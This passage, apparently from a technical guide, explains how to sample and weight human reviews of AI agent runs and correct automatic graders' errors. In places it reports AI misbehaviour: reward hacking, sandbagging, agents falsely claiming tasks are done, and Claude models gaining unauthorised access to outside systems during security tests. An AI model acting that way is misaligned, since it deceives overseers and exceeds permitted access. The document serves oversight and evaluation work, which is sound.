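The reviewers agree on 79% of the runs they read, but would agree on an estimated 92% of all runs. Kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.65 when the team weights the counts before applying the formula. A manager who saw only the unweighted figures might conclude that the reviewers need more training, although most of their disagreements come from a stratum that the team oversampled.

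The gap can be large. In *OSReward*, the best grader matched the human verdict on 89.7% of all runs, but on only 69.7% of a set of 284 hard ones, which the researchers drew mostly from runs the annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, so a grader that marked every run a failure would have done about as well on that set. The lower figure is useful for comparing graders on difficult cases, but it isn't an estimate of how often a grader errs in everyday work.

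### When everyone agrees on the wrong verdict

Sorting by agreement seems to depend on verdicts being safe when graders agree, and there is strong evidence against this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading graders from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the graders erred together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

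If two graders each err with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, both graders would be wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. They would agree on 93.5% of items, and about 5% of the agreed verdicts would be wrong. In the invented example, the graders agreed on 900 runs and were wrong about an estimated 47 of them, also about 5%.

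Replacing one of the two with a very different grader would give the team about five times as many disputes without making the agreed verdicts more reliable. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small ones were right just 66% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, such a pair would disagree on about 35% of items instead of 6.5%, and 5% to 6% of their agreed verdicts would still be wrong.

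Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they contradicted the majority of 100 people. Independent graders of the same quality would almost never have done so. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, and none was an agent run. But Sun and colleagues found the same tendency on agent runs, where a majority vote of the top three graders beat the best single grader by only about a percentage point.

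The graders' shared errors also leaned toward passing failed runs. Across all 27 graders tested, wrongly passing a failed run was three times as common as wrongly failing a good one. The most frequent mistake was accepting an unfinished task, often because the agent had said it was done. When graders make the same mistake, they are therefore likely to have passed a failed run, and a team that reads only disputed runs will miss it.

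Errors that reviewers share make the two-phase estimate less precise, as any weak strata would, but don't bias it as long as the team samples the outputs that every reviewer passed.

Researchers make the same mistake when they correct labels by rechecking only the conflicts. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two models check 235 news summaries for unsupported statements. Both models agreed with the original human label on 194. Two people who could see the models' reasons then re-judged the other 41, and the measured accuracy of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the method treated all 194 agreed labels as correct. If 5% of those were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would be about 92%.

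Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to its problems. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, shows a sound alternative. The researchers retested samples on which the new test and the standard method disagreed and described the findings, but didn't use the retest results to recalculate the test's accuracy. An AI team can likewise publish what it learned from reviewers' disagreements and still calculate the agent's failure rate from the weighted sample.

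Human reviewers can share a mistake as well. As Tallam points out, five people who follow the same incomplete rule will agree consistently and all be wrong. A second reading under that rule won't reveal the problem, however the team samples the runs, but readers who know different things might. In Tallam's example, an official can tell whether the chatbot quoted a government rule accurately, but a citizen can better judge whether anyone could follow the instructions. The retailer could pick a few runs that every grader and reviewer had passed and ask those customers whether they got what they asked for.

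## Using an automatic grader to stretch the human reviews

A grader can judge all 10,000 of a week's runs, which is too many for a review team to read. But if people read only the runs that the grader fails, they won't find the bad runs that it passes by mistake.

Suppose an automatic grader flags 300 of 10,000 runs as failures, and human reviewers confirm 200 of them. If 1% of the 9,700 runs it passed are also failures, that adds 97, so the true failure rate is 2.97% and the grader caught 67% of the failures (200 of 297). Reviewing only the flagged runs would give a failure rate of 2% and no evidence that the grader had missed any failures.

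People confirmed 200 of the 300 flags, which by coincidence is also 67%. Reading the flagged runs can measure only this share.

Medical statisticians call this error *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to patients whose screening test was positive. The screening test then appears to catch every case, because the patients it missed go undiagnosed.

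### Checking the passes

The company can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the passes. If it reads 300 of them and finds three failures, each represents about 32 runs, so the grader missed an estimated 97 failures. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate among passes is 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 280 missed failures. The grader may therefore be catching anywhere from 42% to 91% of failures, while the company had assumed it caught all of them.

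*hacktrace* (2026) studies *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers had an outside annotator label 305 coding runs without seeing the grader's labels. They stratified the sample by the grader's category and added 30 runs that fixed rules had classed as clean and the grader had never judged. The annotator disagreed with nine of the 305 labels, five of them over edits to a test file that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts. Including the clean runs was right, but 30 is a small number. Even if the annotator had found nothing wrong with them, the rule of three would allow a miss rate of up to about 10%.

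*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, took the opposite approach. Its 31 human labels concentrate on difficult cases, especially those where two graders disagreed. Each grader matched the human label on 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts (76%). The researchers say this is a targeted audit and can't give an unbiased estimate of the graders' accuracy. The 76% probably understates that accuracy, whereas checking only flagged runs makes a grader look better than it is.

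For extremely rare events, sampling the passes is impractical. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

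The scan left about 472 million transcripts without further review. If people read 10,000 of those at random and found no incident, then by the rule of three, up to about 140,000 of the transcripts could still contain one. At that scale, a wider filter, or a second filter that works differently, is a better use of effort than random reading. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan catches everything. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, which they aren't, a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

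### The corrected estimate

A team that samples both flags and passes can combine the grader's verdicts on all runs with the human verdicts on a few. The calculation has five steps:

1. Average the grader's scores over every run, counting a fail as 1 and a pass as 0.
2. Draw runs for review with known inclusion probabilities, and have people judge them without seeing the scores.
3. Subtract the grader's score from the human verdict on each reviewed run. The difference is 1 for a failure that the grader missed, −1 for a false alarm and 0 where they agree.
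4. Multiply each difference by the run's weight, add up the results and divide by the total number of runs.
5. Add this correction to the grader's average.

If g_i is the grader's score for run i, y_i the human verdict and w_i the weight, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ g_i + (1/N) Σ w_i (y_i − g_i),

where the first sum covers all N runs and the second only the reviewed ones. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, use the same form for trials in which people would otherwise have to score every essay by hand.

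In the example, the company might review 100 of the flagged runs and 300 of the passes:

| Grader's verdict | Runs | Reviewed | Weight | Human minus grader | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 300 | 100 | 3 | −1 for 33 runs | −99 |
| Pass | 9,700 | 300 | 32.3 | +1 for 3 runs | +97 |

The grader's own count is 300 failures. The corrected count is 300 − 99 + 97 = 298, or 2.98%.

The grader's count was almost right here only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. If an update doubled the misses, the count could stay at 300 while the true number rose to about 394.

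### Why a poor grader doesn't bias the estimate

A run with an inclusion probability of one in 50 appears in one draw out of 50, and its difference counts 50 times when it does. Averaged over all possible draws, each run contributes exactly its own difference, y_i − g_i, so the average correction is the true failure rate minus the grader's average. Adding the grader's average back cancels the grader's scores and leaves the true failure rate.

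This argument holds even if the grader flags runs at random or gets every verdict backwards. Kim describes the estimator as doubly robust, meaning that it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The team knows the selection probabilities because it chose them, whereas in most studies with missing data, researchers have to guess why some values are missing.

A poor grader does make the estimate less precise, because the standard error depends on how much the differences vary. For the example, with 400 reviews:

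| How the company uses the grader | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and reviews runs at random | 0.85 points |
| Random reviews, corrected with verdicts from a coin toss | 2.64 points |
| Random reviews, corrected with the real grader's verdicts | 0.70 points |
| The same, with rescaled verdicts | 0.64 points |
| Reviews 100 flags and 300 passes | 0.57 points |

The coin toss triples the standard error because it adds random differences to half the runs. To prevent this, the company rescales the scores by replacing each verdict with the failure rate that earlier reviews found among runs with that verdict, here 67% for a flag and 1% for a pass. For a coin toss, both rates would be 2.97%, so the scores would no longer affect the result.

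Once the company stratifies by the grader's verdict, subtracting the verdicts changes nothing, because every run in a stratum has the same score. The ordinary stratified estimate is 67 × 3 + 3 × 32.3 = 298, the same as before. The last row of the table is better than the one above it because the company reads a third of the flagged runs instead of one in 25. Subtracting scores helps when the strata are based on something else, such as risk, or when the grader gives finer scores than pass and fail.

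The guarantee can fail if engineers adjust the grader's instructions until they fit the reviewed runs. The grader's scores will then match the human reviews more often on those runs than they would on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The company should tune the grader on one set of reviewed runs and calculate the correction from another. The guarantee also depends on using the same version of the grader on every run.

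The estimate also assumes the human verdict is correct. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) points out that graders that read one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across several. For example, a fraudster might ask for one plausible refund from each of ten accounts. A person who reads one of those transcripts would probably pass it too, so the difference between the human and grader verdicts would be zero and the correction would miss the fraud.

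### Prediction-powered inference

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method of weighting by inclusion probability in 1952, and James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky combined such weights with predictions in 1994. AI researchers mostly know the approach as *prediction-powered inference*, the name Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Adam Fisch and colleagues published a stratified form in 2024, which lets a team correct the grader separately in groups where it makes different mistakes.

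### How many reviews the grader saves

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the grader's scores explain. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 in one half of the items and 0.3 in the other, and 94 reviews divided well between the halves were as informative as 200. A bad division needed 195 reviews to match that, but a plan that reviews both halves at the same rate is a fairer comparison.

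Kim doesn't give that number for this example, but it follows from the paper's variance formula. If n* is the number of human-only reviews to match and p₁ and p₂ are the review rates in the two halves, then

N/n* = 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − p₁)/p₁ + ½ × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − p₂)/p₂.

The 1 on the right stands for the luck involved in which 1,000 items the team graded. The other two terms are the penalty for not having a human verdict on every item. With N = 1,000, n* = 200 and a single rate p, this becomes

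5 = 1 + 0.45 × (1 − p)/p,

so p = 0.45/4.45 ≈ 0.101, or about 101 reviews.

The grader therefore reduces the number of reviews from 200 to about 101, and choosing a different rate for each half saves another seven. That further 7% reduction is in the middle of the 2% to 12.9% range of Kim's other comparisons. The gain is larger when the well-predicted group is the bigger one.

Automatically grading more items helps less and less. With an R² of 0.7, a team that wants to match 200 human reviews needs 65 if it grades 2,000 items, and it will always need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60, however many it grades. With an R² of 0.1, grading barely helps. To match 100 human reviews, the team needs 95 with 200 graded items and 92 with 400.

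High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high R² when failures are rare. The grader in the invented example gives the right verdict on 98% of runs, but its R² is only 0.44, because a grader that passed everything would be right on 97%. If runs are chosen for human review at random, the grader can replace at most 44% of the reviews.

A team has to estimate R² from earlier reviews, and the estimate can be too high if those reviews are few or unrepresentative. The team would then plan too few new reviews and get a less precise result than it wanted. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R².

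### When strata help a grader, and when they don't

Strata usually help when the outputs in each one are similar. With a grader, according to Mozer and colleagues, the grader's errors in each stratum have to be similar instead. Suppose exchanges at the retailer fail 10% of the time and refunds 2%, but the grader judges both perfectly. Separate strata would add nothing, since the grader and the human reviewers would never differ. If both failed 5% of the time but the grader missed every failed exchange and no failed refund, separate strata would be very useful, because the team could move nearly all its reviews to exchanges.

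Mozer and colleagues split the change in variance from stratifying into two parts. The first measures how much the grader's average error varies between strata, and it can only favour stratification. The second depends on how the team divides its reviews among the strata, and a bad division can cancel the benefit. Their best division is Neyman allocation, using the spread of the grader's errors instead of the spread of the verdicts. The team can use the grader's scores to define the strata because they are available before human review.

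The grader's verdict may be the best variable to stratify by. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues had three language models label how relevant documents were to search queries, then studied how many labels people must check to estimate the models' average error. The label predicted errors better than token probabilities did, because each model erred more often on certain labels. Stratifying by label reduced the number of checks needed by 12% to 76%, depending on the model and the document collection. In the best case, the number fell from about 1,045 to 246.

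The same strata worked badly for estimating Cohen's kappa on one of the three collections. For one model, the estimate took 1,782 checks with three strata and 3,025 with two, compared with 1,298 under random sampling. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to lopsided strata, since more than 85% of the documents were labeled "irrelevant" and fell into a single stratum. The estimates were also less accurate. For the largest model, the average estimate with three strata was 0.13 when the true kappa was 0.21, which missed by more than the intended margin of 0.05. The strata in the invented example are also lopsided, with 97% of runs in the "pass" stratum, so a team with rare failures should be wary of estimating kappa this way. The team could report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead.

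Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in return for a smaller error overall. Their starting point is that if a grader catches a share t of failures and raises false alarms on a share f of good outputs, the share it flags is

q = p × t + (1 − p) × f, so p = (q − f)/(t − f).

In the invented example, q is 3%, t is 67.3% and f is 1.03%, which gives the correct rate of 2.97%. The result is very sensitive to f. If the company thought f was 2%, it would estimate a rate of 1.5%, about half the true rate. Overestimating t by ten percentage points would lower the result only to about 2.6%.

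Shen and colleagues estimate p, t and f together, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most likely. They restrict t and f to ranges that the human labels support, which prevents extreme estimates when there are few labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unstratified methods. Grouping the outputs by the grader's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest of the alternatives they tested, which included a stratified form of prediction-powered inference.

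The largest gains came with few human labels. As labels accumulate, the variance shrinks but any bias from a wrong range remains, so unbiased methods eventually do better, according to Shen and colleagues' analysis. A team that needs a quick answer from 50 labels might choose their method, while one that tracks the same rate every week would do better with an unbiased method, whose errors average out over time.

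*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also gives up unbiasedness, and its method seems to work better than stratification. The method estimates how closely a grader's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random sets of outputs and measures how well the grader agrees with other language models on each set. People then label the set where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all outputs. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with using a single random set.

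The comparison provides little evidence about stratified sampling as a whole. Its stratified alternative took equal numbers of outputs from each range of the grader's scores and didn't weight the results back to the population, so it measured the correlation in an artificial mixture. The advantage of Unell and colleagues' method over random selection was also modest in any one trial. Their method came closer to the truth in about 54% of trials, and by 50 labels the two were roughly even. Choosing a sample because it matches a known figure resembles the purposive selection that Neyman argued against, and it likewise gives no protection if the other models share the grader's mistakes.

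### Too many flags to read

An automatic grader can miss failures, which then go unseen, and can give reviewers many false alarms to check. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that models had caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. For *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance by a model, the detection rate was 71% to 81%, and all the cases were synthetic.

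If the retailer had a grader with those figures for ordinary failures, it would catch 314 of the week's 320 failures and raise about 470 false alarms. Reading all 784 flagged runs would take 261 hours, about twice what the team has. The ratio of false alarms to catches also depends on how often the agent fails. The grader wrongly flags 4.9% of good runs. If the agent improved until only 100 runs failed each week, the same grader would raise about five false alarms for every catch, and reviewers might conclude that the grader had got worse.

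For the same reason, benchmark results can be misleading about the workload. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless one. This works well for measuring a grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate, but it means half the examples are bad. On such a set, about 95% of the retailer's flags would be correct, compared with 40% on its real runs.

The rates may not carry over either. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines several sources of reward-hacking examples, the four strongest graders were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long tool-use transcripts than on the other open-ended sources. A grader that does well on short examples may therefore make many more errors on agent runs. Grading only selected excerpts can save money, but results in the benchmark were worse when a weaker model chose the excerpts.

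False alarms may also cluster in runs where the agent tried honestly and failed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and finds that a more capable grader is better at telling hacking from failure. A team looking for misconduct should also measure the two rates separately, because if it measures false alarms mostly on successful runs, it may be unprepared for the number it gets in a week of difficult requests.

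A queue with many false alarms is still very useful for sampling, and the retailer doesn't have to read all of it. With 250 reviews of flagged runs and 150 of unflagged runs, which is close to Neyman allocation, the standard error of the overall failure rate would be about 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for a simple random sample.

The figure of 0.31 assumes the grader catches 98% of failures, which 150 reviews can't confirm. If only six failures remain among the 9,216 unflagged runs, the team has a 91% chance of finding none. But if the team finds none, there could still be up to about 184 by the rule of three, in which case the grader would be catching only 63%. Ten such weeks without a missed failure would lower that limit to about 18 a week and put the catch rate at 94% or more, if neither the agent nor the grader had changed.

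## Combining the five criteria in one review plan

Risk, length, tool use, low confidence and grader disagreement each give a team a reason to read a run, but grouping runs by all five at once leaves too few reviews for each group. If a run either meets a criterion or doesn't, there are 2⁵ = 32 groups, so 400 reviews come to about 12 per group. At the retailer's overall failure rate, a team that reviews 12 runs has a 68% chance of finding no failure. The groups would also differ in size, since 7,000 of the retailer's runs meet none of the criteria and only two or three might meet all five.

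Drawing from a separate list for each criterion doesn't help, because many runs would be on several lists. For example, when an agent can't find an order, it makes more tool calls, the transcript grows, the agent's confidence drops and the graders start to disagree. Suppose the team draws 4% of the long runs and, separately, 8% of the low-confidence ones. A run on both lists has an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.96 × 0.92 = 11.7%, so its weight should be 8.6. If the team gives it the weight of 25 used for long runs, it counts almost three times as much as it should.

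### Merging similar groups

A team can merge groups until each has enough reviews. It might sort runs by how many criteria they meet, or combine groups that failed at similar rates in earlier weeks. Merging reduces precision only if the merged groups fail at different rates.

Even then, merging the strata may lose little precision. Of the retailer's 2,500 runs with a warning sign, 1,500 are long or tool-heavy (2.4% fail), 800 have low confidence (8% fail) and 200 have graders who disagree (25% fail). Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 0.71 points when these three groups are separate strata and 0.75 points when they are combined into one. Keeping them separate saves about 35 reviews a week for the same precision.

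The team should also consider how much harm a failure does. Merging the disputed runs with the high-consequence ones, which fail at 20%, would leave the standard error at 0.71 points. But the team would then have to read both kinds at the same rate, although a failure in a high-consequence run does far more harm.

### Assigning each run to its highest-priority group

Another solution is to rank the criteria and put each run in the first group it fits. *Crash Report Sampling System* (Zhang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US road-safety agency NHTSA does this with police crash reports. Crashes that killed or injured a pedestrian or someone else outside a motor vehicle come first. Those that killed or injured a motorcyclist come next, and the last of the nine strata contains all remaining crashes. A crash that injured both a pedestrian and a motorcyclist therefore belongs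 only to the pedestrian stratum. In 2016, that stratum made up 8.3% of the sample but, after weighting, 2.1% of crashes. The last stratum made up 20.5% of the sample and 37.0% of crashes.

A sensible order for the retailer is high consequence, grader disagreement, low confidence, long or tool-heavy, and then plain runs. This order considers how serious a failure would be before how likely it is.

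| Stratum, in order of priority | Runs | Share that fail | Plan A reviews | Plan A weight | Plan B reviews | Plan B weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 500 | 20% | 150 | 3.3 | 90 | 5.6 |
| Graders disagree | 200 | 25% | 56 | 3.6 | 56 | 3.6 |
| Low confidence | 800 | 8% | 64 | 12.5 | 64 | 12.5 |
| Long or tool-heavy | 1,500 | 2.4% | 60 | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Plain | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 100 | 130 | 53.8 |

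The plans differ only in 60 reviews, which Plan B moves from high-consequence to plain runs.

| Plan | Average failures found | Standard error | Random reviews needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 13 | 0.88 points | 400 |
| Plan A | 51 | 0.95 points | 346 |
| Plan B | 40 | 0.77 points | 523 |
| Neyman, five strata | 26 | 0.71 points | 606 |

Plan A finds four times as many failures as a random sample, but its estimate of the overall failure rate is slightly worse. The plain runs account for 77% of the estimate's variance. In half of all weeks, the 70 plain reviews contain no failures, and each failure they contain in other weeks adds a percentage point to the estimate. Plan B finds 11 fewer failures than Plan A, but its standard error is almost a fifth lower.

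Plan B is the better default for a team that tracks the failure rate every week. Plan A suits a team that is still learning how its agent fails or that cares mostly about total harm. With the losses assumed earlier for each stratum, Plan A's standard error for the week's harm is about 1,430 units, compared with 1,950 for Plan B.

### A complete week

With Plan B, the retailer's week could go like this:

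1. On Monday, the team closes the list of last week's runs and checks the total against billing records.
2. A program measures the refunds, length and tool use of every run. It also collects a confidence score and verdicts from two graders.
3. The program stores the answers for all five criteria, assigns each run to its highest-priority stratum and counts the strata.
4. It draws 90, 56, 64, 60 and 130 runs at random and shuffles them together.
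5. Reviewers judge each run without seeing its stratum or the graders' verdicts.
6. The team weights the failures and publishes the rate with its interval, along with the rate in each stratum.

Suppose the reviewers find 40 failures:

| Stratum | Reviewed | Failures found | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 90 | 19 | 105.6 |
| Graders disagree | 56 | 13 | 46.4 |
| Low confidence | 64 | 5 | 62.5 |
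| Long or tool-heavy | 60 | 2 | 50.0 |
| Plain | 130 | 1 | 53.8 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 318.3 |

The estimated failure rate is 3.2%, with a standard error of about 0.73 points and a rough 95% interval of 1.7% to 4.6%.

The plain reviews also serve the purpose of a separate random reserve. If a new kind of failure affects 1% of all runs and triggers no warning sign, 130 plain reviews have an 85% chance of including at least one affected run in a given week, compared with 33% for the reserve of 40 random runs.

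Readers of the results could easily misunderstand the strata's names. The long or tool-heavy stratum leaves out every long run that met a higher-priority criterion, so its failure rate isn't the rate for long runs in general. Because the team stored all five answers, it can estimate that rate from the same 400 reviews:

| Stratum | Reviewed runs that were long or tool-heavy | Runs represented | Failures among them | Failures represented |
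|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 27 | 150 | 8 | 44 |
| Graders disagree | 20 | 71 | 6 | 21 |
| Low confidence | 16 | 200 | 2 | 25 |
| Long or tool-heavy | 60 | 1,500 | 2 | 50 |

That makes about 141 failures in 1,921 runs, or 7.3%, more than twice the 3.3% that reviewers found in the stratum itself.

### Why Kish's effective sample size is too pessimistic here

Plan A's weights run from 3.3 to 100, and many analysts would be wary of such a spread. A common diagnostic, which takes its name from the statistician Leslie Kish, is

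(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals the number of reviews if all the weights are the same, and it falls as the weights spread out. For Plan A, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 750,000, which gives an effective sample size of 133. A random sample of 133 reviews would have a standard error of 1.52 points, but Plan A's is 0.95 points, the same as for 346 random reviews.

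Kish's formula is too pessimistic here because it assumes that verdicts vary equally among runs with large and small weights. In Plan A, the largest weights belong to plain runs, which nearly all pass. Their verdicts have a variance of 0.0099, about a third of the variance across all 10,000 runs, so large weights increase the variance of the estimate much less than the formula assumes. For Plan B, the formula gives an effective sample size of 234, which makes the plan look much worse than simple random sampling, although it is better.

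Kish's formula is right for anything unrelated to the strata. If 5% of customers in every stratum mention a rival shop, Plan A measures that share only as precisely as 133 random reviews would. The team should therefore use the stratified formula for the failure rate and Kish's for side questions like this one.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Stratified sampling treats a run just above a cut-off very differently from one just below it. The alternative is to give every run its own selection probability, calculated from a score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest had used daily for more than a year to estimate what share of the day's views went to content that broke a given policy.

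Each item gets a sampling weight of

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of times people saw the item that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The chance of picking the item in any one draw is its w divided by the sum of w for all items. (Here, w raises the chance of selection, whereas a weight elsewhere in stratified sampling is one divided by that chance.)

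The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. With both at 0, every item has the same chance. With ν at 1 and γ at 0, an item with ten times the views is ten times as likely to be picked. With both at 1, the risk score matters as much as the views. The small constant ε lets an item be picked even if its score is zero. Items with no score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

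Dividing by the selection probability then removes the bias towards risky items. With the same labelling budget, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, but it found that they correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have been a poor substitute.

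A language model labels most of the sampled items. People check a random subsample, and policy experts keep a separate labelled set for testing the model. The weighting can't correct the model's mistakes, which matter greatly when violations are rare. If one view in 1,000 went to a violation and the model wrongly flagged one harmless view in 1,000, the measured rate would be about twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting the rate but prefer to monitor the model's errors. They also report that day-to-day swings often come more from labelling decisions and changes in topic than from random variation in sampling.

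With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of 5.0% to 6.5% of a policy area's usual rate. By a similar calculation, a retailer with Plan B's 400 reviews would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.1 percentage points between two weeks, which is nearly as large as the retailer's 3.2% failure rate.

### Scores and minimum probabilities

The retailer could use the same formula, replacing views with the money at stake. As in loss-weighted allocation, the best selection probability for estimating harm is roughly proportional to a run's possible loss times the square root of its chance of failure.

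A crude score may be good enough for ranking runs. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 31,264 runs of tool-use tasks by adding up points for warning signs, such as 1.6 for each error signal, 2.2 for each write to a file or other outside record, and 2.8 for each change to stored state. To test the score on 300 runs, they multiplied each sign's points by a random factor between one half and two, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median correlation with the original ranking was 0.989. Giving every sign one point still gave a correlation of 0.952, although the top of the list changed more, with 72% of the runs in either version's top 100 appearing in both.

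The risk score was useful but missed many faulty runs. Among runs that passed their task's automatic test, the 6% with the highest scores contained 61% of those with a fault in how the agent worked. The other 39% of these faulty runs, 1,139 in total, had lower scores. The 61% is probably too high, because the language model that labelled the faults could see each run's risk level.

Any score will give some bad runs a low value, so the minimum sampling probability matters. Pinterest's ε only has to be above zero for the estimate to be unbiased, and in one simulation it was 0.000001. But a constant that small allows enormous weights, which make the estimate unstable, as a high-loss run in the lowest stratum did under loss weighting.

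Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested this by estimating how much grant money to colleges and universities was for research. The grants, reported in US tax filings, totaled $126.4 billion and had 121,070 different descriptions. In one test, the chance that a person read a description depended on the dollars it covered and on how wrong a model's prediction was likely to be. When the predictions were poorly calibrated, this method did worse than sampling by dollars alone. Without a minimum probability of review, the 95% intervals also contained the true total too rarely. Adding a minimum improved the intervals and reduced, but didn't eliminate, the damage from bad predictions.

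The retailer could set a minimum chance of selection by spreading 100 of its 400 reviews evenly over all 10,000 runs and allocating the other 300 by score. Every run would then have at least a 1% chance of selection, and no weight would exceed 100, the largest weight in Plan A.

At 400 reviews a week, strata are probably still better than scores. They guarantee how many runs of each kind reviewers will read, and managers can understand them. Scores make more sense when a team collects thousands of labels a day. A team can also combine the two. For its main human sample, Koomullil's study grouped descriptions into strata by how the automatic readers had voted, then selected within each stratum by dollar value. The retailer could likewise keep its five strata and, among high-consequence runs, make larger refunds more likely to be read.

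If the strata are well chosen, a more elaborate score may add little. In a simple random sample of descriptions, Koomullil's best predictions would have cut the variance of the total by a factor of seven. Once the sample was stratified by the readers' votes, the same predictions narrowed the interval by only 3%.

### Checking labels in common and rare categories

Teams also need to combine criteria when they check labels assigned by a program or model. In OpenClawBench, a program sorted the agents' steps into 13 categories, such as reading a file or sending a message, and people checked 100 of its labels. Liu and colleagues stratified this check by category so that it would not cover only the frequent, easy cases. The reviewers accepted 99 of the labels.

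But the researchers divided the 100 checks almost exactly in proportion to how common the categories were. Reads got 29 checks, while messages and changes to stored state got one each. After one correct label, the true error rate in a category could still be as high as 95%. The 99% therefore describes mainly the common categories, even though a change to stored state added more points to the risk score than almost any other sign. Eight checks per category would have taken about the same effort, and eight correct labels would have lowered the upper limit on a category's error rate to 31%.

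*Harness-Bench* used a more elaborate design for its study of agents' errors. Besides separating runs with full marks from the rest, the researchers divided the rest into score bands, tried to take equal numbers from each band, and then spread the sample across task types. The full set of 6,864 runs also included 620 successful runs chosen for comparison and 56 added to fill gaps. The researchers recorded each run's role and left these additions out of their percentages.

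The published percentages are unweighted, but the sample happened to resemble the benchmark fairly closely. On general tasks, 26% of all runs had full marks, compared with the sample's fixed 25%. The difference is larger for some individual agents, such as Qwen3.8 with the Goose harness, which earned full marks on 18% of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, classified the errors. Two people independently labeled 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the model's labels, and their full sets of labels matched the model's on 98% and 97% of the runs. This is strong evidence that the model classifies common errors accurately, but not rare ones. For example, the model found that the agent had stopped making progress in about 1% of the runs, so a random sample of 100 would include only about one such run. The model also left 1,467 of the 6,864 runs unclassified for lack of evidence, and the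 researchers reported these separately.

### What to record for each draw

Nobody can reconstruct a weight from the verdicts alone. A team should save the following when it draws the sample:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| When the list closed, and how many runs each stratum had | The team can't calculate the weights |
| Each sampled run's stratum, inclusion probability and answers on all five criteria | The team can't estimate the rate for long runs or any other group that spans strata |
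| The random seed and the version of the sampling program | Nobody can confirm that chance picked the runs |
| Whether a run came from the draw or someone added it | Hand-picked failures raise the estimated rate |
| The reviewer, the verdict and the version of the written standard | A change of reviewer can look like a change in the agent |
| The versions of the agent, its tools and the graders | The team can't tell which release a failure belongs to |

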